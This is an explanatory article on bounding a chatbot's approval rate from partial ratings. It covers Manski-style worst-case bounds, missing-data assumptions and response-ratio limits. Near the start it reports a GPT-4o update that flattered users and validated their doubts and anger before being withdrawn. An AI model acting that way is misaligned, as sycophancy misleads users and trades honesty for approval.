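# Estimating a model's approval rate from partial human ratings with partial identification bounds

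## What an approval rate is and why partial ratings do not determine it

The approval rate of an artificial intelligence model is the share of its outputs that people approve of. Chatbot developers mainly collect ratings by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside replies or by paying raters to judge a sample of them. Some outputs remain unrated, and people may decide whether to rate an output partly based on what they think of it. The ratings alone therefore don't determine the approval rate, and any single estimate depends on an assumption about the unrated outputs. Partial identification, a branch of statistics and econometrics, instead gives the range of approval rates that the data and stated assumptions allow.

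An approval rate measures whether people approve of a model's responses, not whether the responses are good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company launched it because the users who tried it had liked it, withdrew it within days, and later called the launch "the wrong call". Even a perfectly measured approval rate would not have caught this fault.

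### Which outputs, whose verdict, on what scale

An approval rate means little until we specify which outputs it covers, whose ratings count and what scale the raters use.

The outputs can be single messages, whole conversations or everything one user received. This choice affects both the share of outputs that are rated and the approval rate. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used Cider Chat, an internal coding assistant, over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and those clicks fell in about 120 of some 6,300 conversations (2%). A conversation with four good replies and a fifth that ruins the work is 80% approved by message, but its user may count the whole conversation as a failure. Counting by user gives each person equal weight, so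 one person with 300 conversations no longer outweighs 100 people with two each.

The population also changes over time. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose prompts had a more negative tone in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). The approval rate for each month's conversations can therefore rise because unhappy users have left, even if the model has not changed.

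The user knows what they wanted, while a hired rater can check facts and apply a written standard but has to guess at the user's purpose. How well outsiders can judge a user's satisfaction seems to depend on what they see. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), three annotators judged whether users were satisfied from the users' messages, without seeing the chatbot's replies. Their agreement averaged 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the Google study, two authors who did see the replies reached 0.72 when they labelled the sentiment of developers' prompts. The tasks differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but neither figure supports treating a hired rater's verdict as the user's own.

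A rating can also depend on when the user gives it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes about 50 cases where users sent relatives or romantic interests messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many of these users soon wrote that they regretted it. A user like this might have given the draft a thumbs-up on reading it and a thumbs-down an hour later.

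The scale here has two values, approve and disapprove. Five-star ratings need a cut-off before they yield an approval rate, and moving the cut-off from four stars to three raises the rate even if nobody's opinion changes. A two-valued scale also requires everyone to have an opinion. The approval rate includes the answers that people who gave no rating would have given, and some of them may have had no opinion until asked. In the Google data, about 75% of developers' turns were neutral in tone. The wording of the question, including whether it offers a "neither" option, is therefore part of the definition of the rate.

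### Two invented examples

Two examples with invented round numbers run through everything that follows.

In the feedback-button example, a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations in a month, each with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Users rate 4,000 conversations, 2,800 of them positively. The unit is the conversation, and the verdict is the user's own.

In the rating-panel example, a developer randomly samples 1,000 of the model's outputs and sends them to hired raters. The raters rate 900 of them and approve 720. The other 100 outputs have no rating, perhaps because a rater ran out of time or skipped a reply that was long and confusing.

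Four symbols describe both cases. The approval rate, θ, is the share of all outputs in the stated population that the stated people approve of or would approve of. The rated share, p, is the share of those outputs that received a rating. Approval among the rated is a, and approval among the unrated is u. Since every output is either rated or unrated,

θ = pa + (1 − p)u.

The records give p and a. They do not give u, because nobody collected those verdicts.

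For the feedback button, p = 0.04 and a = 0.70, so θ = 0.028 + 0.96u. For the rating panel, p = 0.90 and a = 0.80, so θ = 0.72 + 0.10u. The panel's p and a come from a random sample of 1,000 outputs, so they estimate the values for all outputs, subject to sampling error. The unknown u has a weight of 96% for the button and 10% for the panel. If a dashboard shows "70% positive" for the button, that figure is a, which describes only the 4,000 rated conversations.

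The two values of θ could differ even if both examples used the same model, because one concerns users' verdicts on their own conversations and the other hired raters' verdicts on single outputs.

### The same 4,000 ratings from two different models

Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 conversations in the month. Users approve of 90,000 conversations with the well-liked chatbot and 30,000 with the disliked one. The two chatbots' users also differ in how readily they click to rate a conversation.

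| | Well-liked model | Disliked model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users approve of | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Ratings from these users | 2,800 (3.1%) | 2,800 (9.3%) |
| Conversations that users disapprove of | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Ratings from these users | 1,200 (12%) | 1,200 (1.7%) |
| Approval among the rated, a | 70% | 70% |
| Approval among the unrated, u | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| Approval rate, θ | 90% | 30% |

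Both chatbots produce 4,000 ratings, 2,800 of them positive. An analyst who has only the ratings and the total number of conversations cannot tell which chatbot produced them. Both rating patterns are plausible. With the well-liked model, people who disapprove are about four times as likely to leave a rating as people who approve, as one would expect if annoyance prompts complaints. With the disliked model, people who approve are between five and six times as likely to leave a rating as people who disapprove, which could happen if most disappointed users close the window without rating.

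Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, express the problem in a form that covers any discrete rating scale. For each possible verdict, the share of the whole population that holds it equals the share that holds it and also leaves a rating, divided by the chance that a person with that verdict leaves a rating. Let π₁ be that chance for people who approve and π₀ the chance for people who disapprove. In the feedback-button example,

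θ = 0.028/π₁ and 1 − θ = 0.012/π₀.

The two shares must sum to one, which gives

0.028/π₁ + 0.012/π₀ = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of chances solve it. Each pair fits the ratings equally well but implies its own approval rate. The table lists two of these pairs.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, found the same indeterminacy in an experiment. They took a public dataset of chatbot replies, treated GPT-4's quality scores as the truth, and simulated sparse feedback in which dissatisfied users clicked more often. They then fitted several Bayesian models to this feedback. The models that had only weak prior information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond all missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points. Morandi and Viswanathan attribute these errors to the many combinations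 of quality and response rates that fit the feedback counts equally well. More elaborate models of the same counts did not solve the problem, but outside information about the response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

### Why more traffic does not help

This uncertainty differs from sampling error, the chance variation that comes from seeing only a sample. If the 4,000 ratings were a random draw from all conversations, the usual 95% margin around 70% would be about 1.4 percentage points. With ten times the traffic, or 1,000,000 conversations and 40,000 ratings, the margin would fall below half a point. But if each count in the table were also multiplied by ten, a model that 900,000 users approve of and a model that 300,000 approve of would still produce identical ratings.

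Statisticians therefore ask separately what unlimited data of the same kind would show. A quantity is point identified if such data would fix it at one value, and partially identified if they would only narrow it to a set of values. Approval among the rated is point identified in both examples, but the approval rate is only partially identified unless the analyst adds an assumption about u. Chen and colleagues accordingly first define their bounds as if the distribution of the observed data were known exactly, then deal with estimation from a finite sample.

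The rating panel has both sampling error and missing ratings. A thousand outputs is a modest sample, so drawing more would reduce the sampling error. But if one output in ten still came back without a rating, the term 0.10u would remain however many were drawn.

### Three ways for a rating to be missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance of observing a value. For approval, that chance may depend on the verdict itself or on recorded features of the output, such as its topic, language or length.

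Ratings are missing completely at random when every output has the same chance of receiving one. This would happen if a chatbot asked a random 4% of its users for a rating and all of them answered. Then u = a apart from chance differences, and the 70% in the feedback-button example would be a fair estimate of θ. Anyone who reports the plain average of thumbs as the approval rate assumes that ratings are missing completely at random, or that u happens to equal a anyway.

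Ratings are missing at random when, among outputs with the same recorded features, the chance of a rating does not depend on the verdict. The name is confusing because that chance may still vary with the features, so the condition is weaker than missing completely at random. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 conversations concern programming and that their users leave 3,000 of the 4,000 ratings, 65% of them positive. The other 80,000 conversations produce 1,000 ratings, 85% of them positive. The total is still 2,800 positive ratings. If ratings are missing at random given the topic, we can estimate the approval rate by weighting each group by its share of conversations rather than its share of ratings, which gives 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.81. The plain average of 70% was too low because users in programming conversations left ratings more often and a smaller share of their ratings were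 positive.

Ratings are missing not at random when the chance of a rating depends on the verdict even among conversations with the same recorded characteristics. For example, a programmer whose code failed may be more likely to leave a rating than one whose code ran, even though both conversations have the same recorded topic, and weighting the ratings by topic cannot correct for that difference.

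Morandi and Viswanathan describe chatbot feedback as missing not at random, but the basic version of their correction assumes that, within a topic, whether a user leaves feedback is unrelated to the verdict. This amounts to assuming that feedback is missing at random given the topic. They call this a strong assumption, and their preferred model relaxes it using prior information about response rates.

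An analyst can use the records to compare how often users rate programming and cooking conversations, and a clear difference means the ratings are not missing completely at random. The analyst cannot use the records to check whether the chance of a rating depends on the verdict within a topic, because that comparison requires the verdicts of users who did not rate.

### Evidence on who leaves a rating

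Published figures for explicit feedback on chatbots are scarce and come from different products. The 2% figure from Google is the share of conversations that software developers rated on an internal tool, in a sample limited to people who had made more than ten requests. The positive share comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who sampled one in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and kept the replies that had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a further message from the user. Of the roughly 60,000 items left, 86% had a thumbs-up. Chatterji and colleagues warn that this restricted sample may not be fully representative, and it leaves out anyone who rated a reply and then stopped writing. The 2% and the 86% should not be combined as the p and a of a single chatbot.

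Research on online reviews gives more direct evidence that raters select themselves. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) distinguish two biases in product reviews. Acquisition bias arises because people who buy a product mostly expected to like it. Underreporting bias arises because buyers with extreme opinions, good or bad, are more likely to write a review than buyers with moderate ones. Together they produce a J-shaped distribution, with many top ratings, a smaller cluster at the bottom and few in between. Only underreporting is a missing-data problem for θ as defined here, because acquisition bias concerns people who never entered the population, much like the unhappy users who stop using a chatbot. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020), a study of hotel guests, also found that guests were more motivated to post extreme ratings, especially negative ones, though this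 tendency was weaker among people familiar with posting reviews.

These effects may differ in size for chatbots, because a review is public and takes some effort, while a thumb is private and takes a second. Selection is still a serious concern with thumbs data. For *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had 100,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which users had clicked at least one thumb, but they ran most of their analysis on a separate uniform sample of about 100,000 because of the "potential for strong selection bias" in the thumbs. They also had a language model classify whether the chatbot had completed each user's task. Across types of work activity, the completion rate and the positive share of thumbs correlated at above 0.75. This gives some reassurance that thumbs indicate which activities go well, but little that they indicate the overall approval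 rate, since a bias that lowered every activity's positive share by twenty points would not change the correlation.

The direction of the selection is harder to establish than its existence. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users are more common in the feedback channel, and they cite a deployed system with 34% approval among the rated and a "true" quality of 83%. The 83% comes from an earlier publication of the correction method itself, so it is weak evidence about what users who gave no rating thought. In the Google data, negative prompts outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, but this may only be because developers have to write a correction to get a better answer and gain nothing by writing thanks. ChatGPT's 86% positive thumbs are consistent with selection in either direction. People who disapproved would be over-represented among the clicks if 95% of all users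 approved, and under-represented if 70% did.

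## Bounds that assume nothing about the unrated outputs

The only unknown in θ = pa + (1 − p)u is u, approval among the unrated. Since u is a share, it lies between 0 and 1. If people disapprove of every unrated output, u = 0 and θ = pa. If they approve of every one, u = 1 and θ = pa + 1 − p. Whatever they think,

pa ≤ θ ≤ pa + 1 − p.

The worst-case lower bound, pa, is the share of all outputs with a positive rating. The worst-case upper bound, 1 − p(1 − a), is one minus the share with a negative rating. In the feedback-button example, 2,800 of 100,000 conversations have a thumbs-up and 1,200 have a thumbs-down, so the approval rate lies between 0.028 and 0.988. In the rating-panel example, raters approve 720 of 1,000 outputs and disapprove of 180, so it lies between 0.72 and 0.82, ignoring sampling error.

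The bounds require no assumptions about the unrated outputs, but they do require that every recorded rating be the person's true verdict. The panel's bounds also depend on the random draw. If the developer had picked 1,000 easy outputs instead, the range from 0.72 to 0.82 would describe only those outputs.

The scale must also have known upper and lower limits. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived the bounds for any quantity with such limits and contrasted it with the logarithm of a worker's wage, which has no obvious upper limit. If a quantity has no upper limit, a few enormous missing values could move its average arbitrarily far. The share of workers who earn less than a stated wage still has bounds, because a share always lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, a developer who asks users how many minutes a chatbot saved them cannot bound the average without capping the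 answers, but can bound the share of users who saved at least ten minutes.

### Why the data allow no narrower interval

The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is possible. To prove this, take any value v from pa to pa + 1 − p, and set

u = (v − pa)/(1 − p).

Because v is at least pa, this u is not negative. Because v is at most pa + 1 − p, this u is not above 1. It is therefore a possible share, and we can describe a population that has it: a share p of the outputs carries ratings, a share a of those ratings is positive, and people would approve of a share u of the rest. The approval rate in this population is pa + (1 − p)u = v, and its records show exactly the p and a that the analyst has, so the records cannot rule v out. A value outside the interval would need u to be negative or greater than 1, which is impossible. The interval is therefore the whole identified set.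 (If p = 1 there is nothing left to fill in, and θ = a.)

For example, suppose the feedback-button chatbot's approval rate is 60%. That requires u = (0.60 − 0.028)/0.96, or about 0.596, so users would approve of 57,200 of the 96,000 unrated conversations. Then 4.7% of approving users clicked (2,800 of 60,000), as did 3% of disapproving users (1,200 of 40,000). The records are consistent with this, and a similar calculation shows that they are also consistent with an approval rate of 10% or 95%.

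Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, distinguishes a sharp region, which contains only the possible values and all of them, from an outer region, which may also contain impossible ones. "Between 0 and 1" is an outer region for the panel's approval rate. An outer region is sometimes easier to compute and can be enough to answer a question, but it does not use all the available information. The sharp interval for the approval rate takes one line of arithmetic, so there is no reason to use a wider one.

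Sharp bounds also provide a check on single estimates. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, advise researchers to discard any estimate that falls outside the bounds, since the nearer endpoint always has a smaller bias. Imputation, which fills in each missing verdict with a guess, always gives an estimate within the bounds because the guesses average between 0 and 1. Reweighting the observed ratings can produce an estimate outside them, and Horowitz and Manski show that this happens when researchers apply weights built for a whole survey to a subgroup. If reweighting moved the panel's estimate to 0.84, the developer would know that something was wrong with the weights, because 180 recorded disapprovals out of 1,000 limit the approval rate to at most 0.82.

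### The width is the unrated share

The upper bound minus the lower bound is 1 − p, so the interval's width does not depend on a or the number of outputs. The interval is 96 points wide for the feedback button and 10 points wide for the panel, even though the button collects more than four times as many ratings.

Election polls have the same problem on a similar scale. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. With these figures, the worst-case formula gives a range of 0.7% to 99.4% for his support, while the published margin of sampling error was 2.8 points.

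A high response rate makes the interval much more useful, but the interval is often still wider than the sampling error. Horowitz and Manski used a long-running American survey of people born between 1957 and 1964 to estimate their employment rate in 1991. Of the 6,812 people in the original random sample, 4,332 reported a job, 1,224 reported none, and 1,256 gave no answer. The employment rate therefore lay between about 64% and 82%. This interval was 18 percentage points wide, while the standard error of each endpoint was only about half a point. Horowitz and Manski expect the interval's width to exceed the sampling error in general, except where the sample is quite small or nearly everyone responds.

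For dashboard readers who insist on a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the interval, pa + (1 − p)/2, because it minimizes the largest possible bias. The midpoint can be wrong by at most half the interval's width, while the approval rate among rated outputs, a, can be wrong by up to (1 − p) times the larger of a and 1 − a. For the panel, the midpoint is 0.77, with a largest error of 5 points, while the usual figure of 0.80 could be 8 points too high. For the feedback button, the midpoint is 0.508, with a largest error of 48 points, against 67 points for the usual 0.70. This improvement is of little use, because when p is tiny the midpoint stays close to 50% whatever users click, and a dashboard that showed it would hardly change from month to month.

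A finer rating scale doesn't help either. Suppose raters give scores from 1 to M and the average among the rated is m. The mean over all outputs is smallest when every missing score is 1 and largest when every missing score is M:

pm + (1 − p) ≤ mean rating ≤ pm + M(1 − p).

The interval's width is (M − 1)(1 − p), which Chen and colleagues derive by linear programming. If the panel used five stars and its 900 ratings averaged 4.1, the mean for all outputs would lie between 3.79 and 4.19. This interval is 0.4 stars wide, a tenth of the scale's four-star range, just as the panel's interval for approval covers a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. At the feedback button's 4% response rate, the interval would cover 3.84 of the four stars.

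### Why splitting the data by topic does not narrow the bounds

Analysts often try to repair uneven feedback by dividing the outputs into groups. Let topic j make up a share wⱼ of all outputs, and let pⱼ and aⱼ be its rated share and its approval among the rated. The worst-case bounds for the topic are pⱼaⱼ and pⱼaⱼ + 1 − pⱼ. Averaging the lower bounds across topics, weighted by size, gives

Σ wⱼpⱼaⱼ = pa,

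because wⱼpⱼaⱼ is the share of all outputs that belong to topic j and have a positive rating, and adding these shares across topics gives the share of all outputs with a positive rating. The average width is

Σ wⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = 1 − p,

because the topics' unrated outputs add up to all the unrated outputs. Both endpoints come out exactly where they were.

The split of the feedback-button data into programming and other conversations shows this in numbers.

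| | Programming | Everything else | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Rated share | 0.15 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |
| Approval among the rated | 0.65 | 0.85 | |
| Lower bound | 0.0975 | 0.0106 | 0.028 |
| Upper bound | 0.9475 | 0.9981 | 0.988 |

The earlier estimate for these two topics was a single number, 81%, because it assumed that ratings were missing at random, not because it split the outputs by topic. Splitting them further by language, conversation length or time of day would add rows without changing the final interval.

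Separate bounds for each topic can still be useful, because their widths differ. In a study of homeless people discussed below, Manski found that men who had once held better-paid jobs were harder to trace, so the bounds widened from 0.24–0.55 at an income of $50 a week to 0.23–0.66 at $600. If most people leave ratings on one topic, a developer may learn something definite about that topic while learning almost nothing about the whole product.

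### When the bounds settle a claim

Suppose a developer wants to show that the approval rate exceeds a threshold t. Because θ could be as low as pa, the ratings prove the claim only if

pa > t.

To prove that the approval rate exceeds t, positive ratings must make up more than a share t of all outputs. Since a cannot exceed 1, the rated share p must also exceed t. Proving majority approval, for instance, requires ratings on more than half of all outputs, even if every rating is positive. If some ratings are negative, the requirement rises to p > t/a. With 70% approval among the rated conversations, the feedback-button chatbot would need ratings on more than 71% of all its conversations (roughly 71,400 instead of 4,000) to prove majority approval.

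To show that the approval rate is below t, the highest possible value must be below t. That means pa + 1 − p < t, or equivalently

p(1 − a) > 1 − t.

To refute a claim of approval rate t, negative ratings must cover more than 1 − t of all outputs, so p must exceed 1 − t. When t is high, refuting the claim is much easier than proving it. For example, refuting a claim of 95% approval requires negative ratings on just over 5% of outputs, while proving it requires positive ratings on more than 95%.

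| Claim | Condition | Feedback button | Rating panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is above 50% | pa > 0.50 | unsettled | proved |
| Approval is above 75% | pa > 0.75 | unsettled | unsettled |
| Approval is below 85% | p(1 − a) > 0.15 | unsettled | proved |
| Approval is below 99% | p(1 − a) > 0.01 | proved | proved |

The panel entries do not account for sampling error, which matters when an endpoint is close to the threshold. "Unsettled" means the records are consistent with both the claim and its denial. An unsettled entry is not evidence that the claim is false, or that it is equally likely to be true or false.

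With 4% of conversations rated, the ratings cannot show whether the approval rate is above or below a threshold between 4% and 96%. The rate could be as low as 4% even if all 4,000 ratings were positive, and as high as 96% even if all were negative. Most thresholds that a developer would care about fall in that range.

### From the Kinsey report to partial identification

In 1950 the American Statistical Association set up a committee to appraise the statistical methods in *Sexual Behavior in the Human Male*, the study by Alfred Kinsey and his collaborators. Nonresponse was a worry because people who refuse to discuss their sex lives may differ from people who agree. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey (1953) published the committee's main text as *Statistical Problems of the Kinsey Report*, and the association published the full 338-page report in 1954. According to Horowitz and Manski, nine of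 its pages use bounds of the same form to show how much nonresponse could have changed Kinsey's figures. The three statisticians also concluded that nonresponse was a bigger problem than sampling error.

Cochran still considered intervals computed by setting all the missing answers to 0 and then to 1 in the 1977 edition of his sampling textbook, though he did not recommend them with any enthusiasm. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that nobody followed up the idea, as Dominitz and Manski do, or that later researchers did not pursue it, as Horowitz and Manski say with regret. But survey statisticians mostly put their effort into weights and imputation.

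Molinari traces economists' use of bounds back to Gini in 1921 and Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a regression line when the data contained measurement error, and to Marschak and Andrews in 1944, who bounded production functions. None of these studies dealt with people who fail to answer.

Manski took up missing answers because of a study of homelessness. Piliavin and Sosin had interviewed a random sample of homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985 and wanted to know how many had a home six months later, but they could find only some of them again. They traced 64 of the 106 men, and 21 of those had a home. Manski's lower bound assumes that none of the 42 missing men had a home, which gives 21/106, or 20%. His upper bound assumes that all of them did, which gives 63/106, or 59%. The researchers traced 14 of the 31 women and found 3 with a home, so the bounds for women were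 10% and 65%.

Manski presented the idea as new in 1988, and the *Journal of Human Resources* published his article the following year. His later paper with Horowitz credits the Kinsey committee's earlier work. Manski also suggested why economists had overlooked something so simple. Their work on selectively missing data developed in the 1970s, when most econometricians were fitting models with a fixed mathematical form. They often studied the logarithm of wages, which has no obvious upper limit. They were also used to treating a quantity as either identified or not.

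In 1990 Manski extended the bounds to treatment effects, where the missing data are the outcomes people would have had under the treatment they did not receive. Chen and colleagues credit the bounds on a mean rating to his 2003 book, *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. Molinari counts these publications among the foundations of a systematic research programme in which an analyst first works out what can be concluded from the data alone, then reports how each added assumption changes the answer.

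### The dispute over wide bounds

The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. Cochran conceded this in his textbook, and Manski acknowledged in 1988 that most econometricians thought bounds "rarely informative". The objection is a serious one for chatbot feedback. The Google developers described earlier rated about 2% of their conversations, which would leave an interval about 98 percentage points wide.

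Manski first answered with the homelessness study, where he had bounded the result without assuming anything about the people who had disappeared. The bounds for men rule out that two-thirds of them had found a home. But the intervals for men and women both include 50%, so neither shows whether most of the group was still homeless. The strength of this answer depends on the response rate. The researchers in Minneapolis traced 60% of the men, so the answer helps little with a feedback button, where the response rate is much lower.

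*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), a study of poverty in Australia, offers a different defence of wide bounds, which is that they may still be good enough to compare two populations. That is true if the populations differ by a large amount and enough people respond, but at a 4% response rate, two chatbots' intervals would always overlap.

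Manski's more important reply is that if the data allow every value from 0.028 to 0.988, anyone who reports a narrower range from the same data has added an assumption that the data cannot test. If the 70% on the feedback-button dashboard is used as an estimate of the approval rate, 2.8 of those 70 points come from the ratings and the other 67.2 come from assuming that u equals a. For the panel's 80%, 72 points come from the ratings and 8 from the same assumption.

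Researchers can make such assumptions without noticing. When Horowitz and Manski applied the standard weights to the employment survey, they got an employment rate of 79.6%, well inside the bounds. For that figure to be right, 86.7% of nonrespondents must have had jobs, compared with 78% of respondents. Other research on the same survey had found that people who dropped out were less likely to be employed than those who stayed. This doesn't prove the weighted figure wrong, but few researchers who used the weights would have chosen to defend that assumption.

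In his 2003 book, Manski called the underlying trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Horowitz and Manski, who describe their analysis as "unabashedly conservative", add that worst-case bounds create common ground. One analyst may believe that annoyed users click more often and another that delighted users do, but both must accept the same interval. They can then debate the assumptions on which they disagree. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, applies the same argument to government figures, which agencies commonly publish as single numbers with no measure of error.

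An interval from 3% to 99% is still not useful to someone deciding whether to release a model. Critics also fairly object that its endpoints require very strange behaviour. The approval rate could be 0.028 only if every user who approved left a rating and just 1,200 of the 97,200 who disapproved did, which would make approving users 81 times as likely to leave one. It could be 0.988 only if disapproving users were about 35 times as likely. Hardly anyone would believe either, but a critic who rejects them is relying on a belief about who leaves ratings, and can state that belief openly as a limit on the response ratio.

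## Assumptions about who leaves a rating

For the feedback button, the worst-case endpoints are possible only if approving users are dozens of times as likely to leave a rating as disapproving users, or the reverse. An analyst who finds that implausible can limit the response ratio, k, which is how many times as likely a person who disapproves is to leave a rating as a person who approves. If 6% of disapproving users and 3% of approving users click a button, k is 2, and if those rates are swapped, k is 1/2. Assuming an exact value of k shrinks the interval to a single number.

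### From the response ratio to the approval rate

Let π₁ again be the chance that a person who approves leaves a rating, and π₀ the chance for a person who disapproves. Positive ratings then cover a share θπ₁ of all outputs, and negative ratings cover (1 − θ)π₀. The records give these shares as pa and p(1 − a). Dividing the positive share by the negative share gives

a/(1 − a) = [θ/(1 − θ)] × (π₁/π₀).

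The odds of a share are the share divided by the remainder, so a/(1 − a) is odds(a), the number of positive ratings for each negative one. Since k = π₀/π₁,

odds(θ) = k × odds(a),

or, solved for the approval rate,

θ = ka/(ka + 1 − a).

In the feedback-button example, odds(a) is 2,800/1,200, or 2.33. If disapproving users are three times as likely to click, the odds of approval are 7 and the approval rate is 87.5%. If approving users are three times as likely to click, the approval rate is about 44%. The dashboard's 70% corresponds to k = 1, where both groups are equally likely to click.

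The ratio compares the two groups' average chances of leaving a rating, so the formula holds however much individuals differ within each group. This matters because some users rate everything and most never leave a rating.

### A limit in both directions

Suppose an analyst has no view about which group clicks more but doubts that either is more than five times as likely to click as the other. Then k lies between 1/5 and 5, and the odds of approval lie between 0.467 and 11.67. The approval rate is therefore between 0.318 and 0.921. This interval is 60 percentage points wide, compared with 96 for the worst-case bounds. It narrowly excludes the 30% approval rate of the disliked chatbot described earlier, whose approving users were 5.4 times as likely to click as its disapproving users.

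The rated share, p, does not appear in the formula. If 70% of ratings are positive, the interval is the same whether users rate 0.4% or 14% of conversations. Getting more people to click narrows the interval only if it also gives the analyst a reason to tighten the limit on k.

The rated share matters again when the worst-case bounds are tighter than the limits from k. The approval rate must satisfy both sets of limits because no group can have more than a 100% chance of leaving a rating. With 70% approval among rated conversations, the worst-case upper bound falls below the upper limit from k, 0.921, when users rate more than 26% of conversations. The worst-case lower bound rises above the lower limit from k, 0.318, when they rate more than 45%.

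Limiting the response ratio k to between 1/5 and 5 does not narrow the rating panel's bounds. The panel's odds(a) is 4, so this limit would allow approval rates from 0.444 to 0.952, but the worst-case bounds already confine the rate to between 0.72 and 0.82. With 900 of 1,000 outputs rated, disapproved outputs can be at most 1.14 times as likely to have a rating as approved ones, and approved outputs at most 1.56 times as likely as disapproved ones. A limit on k narrows the panel's bounds only if it is tighter than that.

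Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means*, derived bounds of this kind for any average and applied them to needles collected by a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven. Their method starts from the Hájek estimator, which weights each observation by one over its chance of entering the sample and divides by the sum of the weights. These chances are unknown, so the analyst sets a lowest and a highest value for them, then finds the smallest and largest averages possible within that range. For a yes-or-no verdict, the average is largest when every approval has the greatest weight and every disapproval the smallest. Scaling all the weights equally does not change the average, so only the ratio of the highest chance to the lowest matters, and the result is the odds formula above.

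*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) tries to narrow these bounds by adding assumptions about the shape of the whole population's distribution, such as symmetry. These assumptions do little for approval, because it has only two values and the approval rate determines the whole distribution. They could help with star ratings, but symmetry would be an odd assumption for a product that most people love and a few hate.

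Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, object that Aronow and Lee's bounds are often implausibly wide, even with reasonable limits on each user's chance of leaving a rating. They narrow the bounds with facts about the population, such as the response rate. Suppose an analyst believes that between 1% and 20% of each group of users leave a rating. The highest chance is 20 times the lowest, so the odds formula alone allows approval rates from 0.104 to 0.979. The analyst also knows that users gave a thumbs-up in 2.8% of conversations and a thumbs-down in 1.2%. If at most 20% of approving users left a rating, at least 0.028/0.20 = 14% of all users approve. Likewise, at least 0.012/0.20 = 6% disapprove. The approval rate is therefore between 0.14 and 0.94.

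A developer may find a cap on the click rate easier to judge than a ratio. With a cap of 10%, the interval would be 0.28 to 0.88. A cap of 100% gives the worst-case bounds.

### Assuming that unhappy users rate more often

An analyst may be willing to assume which group is more likely to leave a rating, but not by how much. If people who disapprove are at least as likely to leave a rating as people who approve, k is at least 1 and the approval rate is at least a, while the upper bound is unchanged. The approval rate then lies between 0.70 (the dashboard's figure) and 0.988 for the feedback button, and between 0.80 and 0.82 for the panel. If the analyst also assumes that k is at most 5, the feedback-button interval shrinks to 0.70–0.921.

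The assumption is convenient for a developer because it can only raise the estimate above the plain average. If approving users rate more often instead, the approval rate lies between 0.028 and the plain average of 0.70.

Evidence from other kinds of feedback doesn't support a general rule that unhappy people rate more often. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, a study of eBay, found that traders were more likely to post feedback when satisfied. Buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other and sometimes returned a good or bad rating in kind, whereas chatbots don't rate their users. But reviews of ordinary products show a similar pattern. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2018) examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and named underreporting bias, described earlier, as the main reason that reviews cluster at the extremes.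 The published version (2020) calls it an important driver rather than the main one. According to Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive*, a summary of the research, people with favourable opinions were much more likely to submit a review than those with negative or moderate ones.

If delighted and angry users both rate often and everyone else rarely does, the response is U-shaped. k can still be above or below 1, because it depends on the share of approving users who are delighted and the share of disapproving users who are angry. Suppose delighted and angry users each rate 11% of their conversations, and users with milder opinions rate 1%. Two invented chatbots could then produce the feedback-button data as follows.

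| | Broadly liked model | Niche model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with delighted users | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Conversations with content users | 60,000 | 16,000 |
| Conversations with mildly disappointed users | 10,000 | 54,000 |
| Conversations with angry users | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Positive ratings | 2,200 + 600 = 2,800 | 2,640 + 160 = 2,800 |
| Negative ratings | 100 + 1,100 = 1,200 | 540 + 660 = 1,200 |
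| Response ratio, k | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| Approval rate, θ | 80% | 40% |

The broadly liked model satisfies the one-direction assumption because half of the users who disapprove of it are angry, while only a quarter of those who approve are delighted. The assumption fails for the niche model because most users who approve of it are delighted and most who disapprove are only slightly disappointed. An analyst who made the assumption anyway would report that at least 70% of users approve of the niche model when only 40% do.

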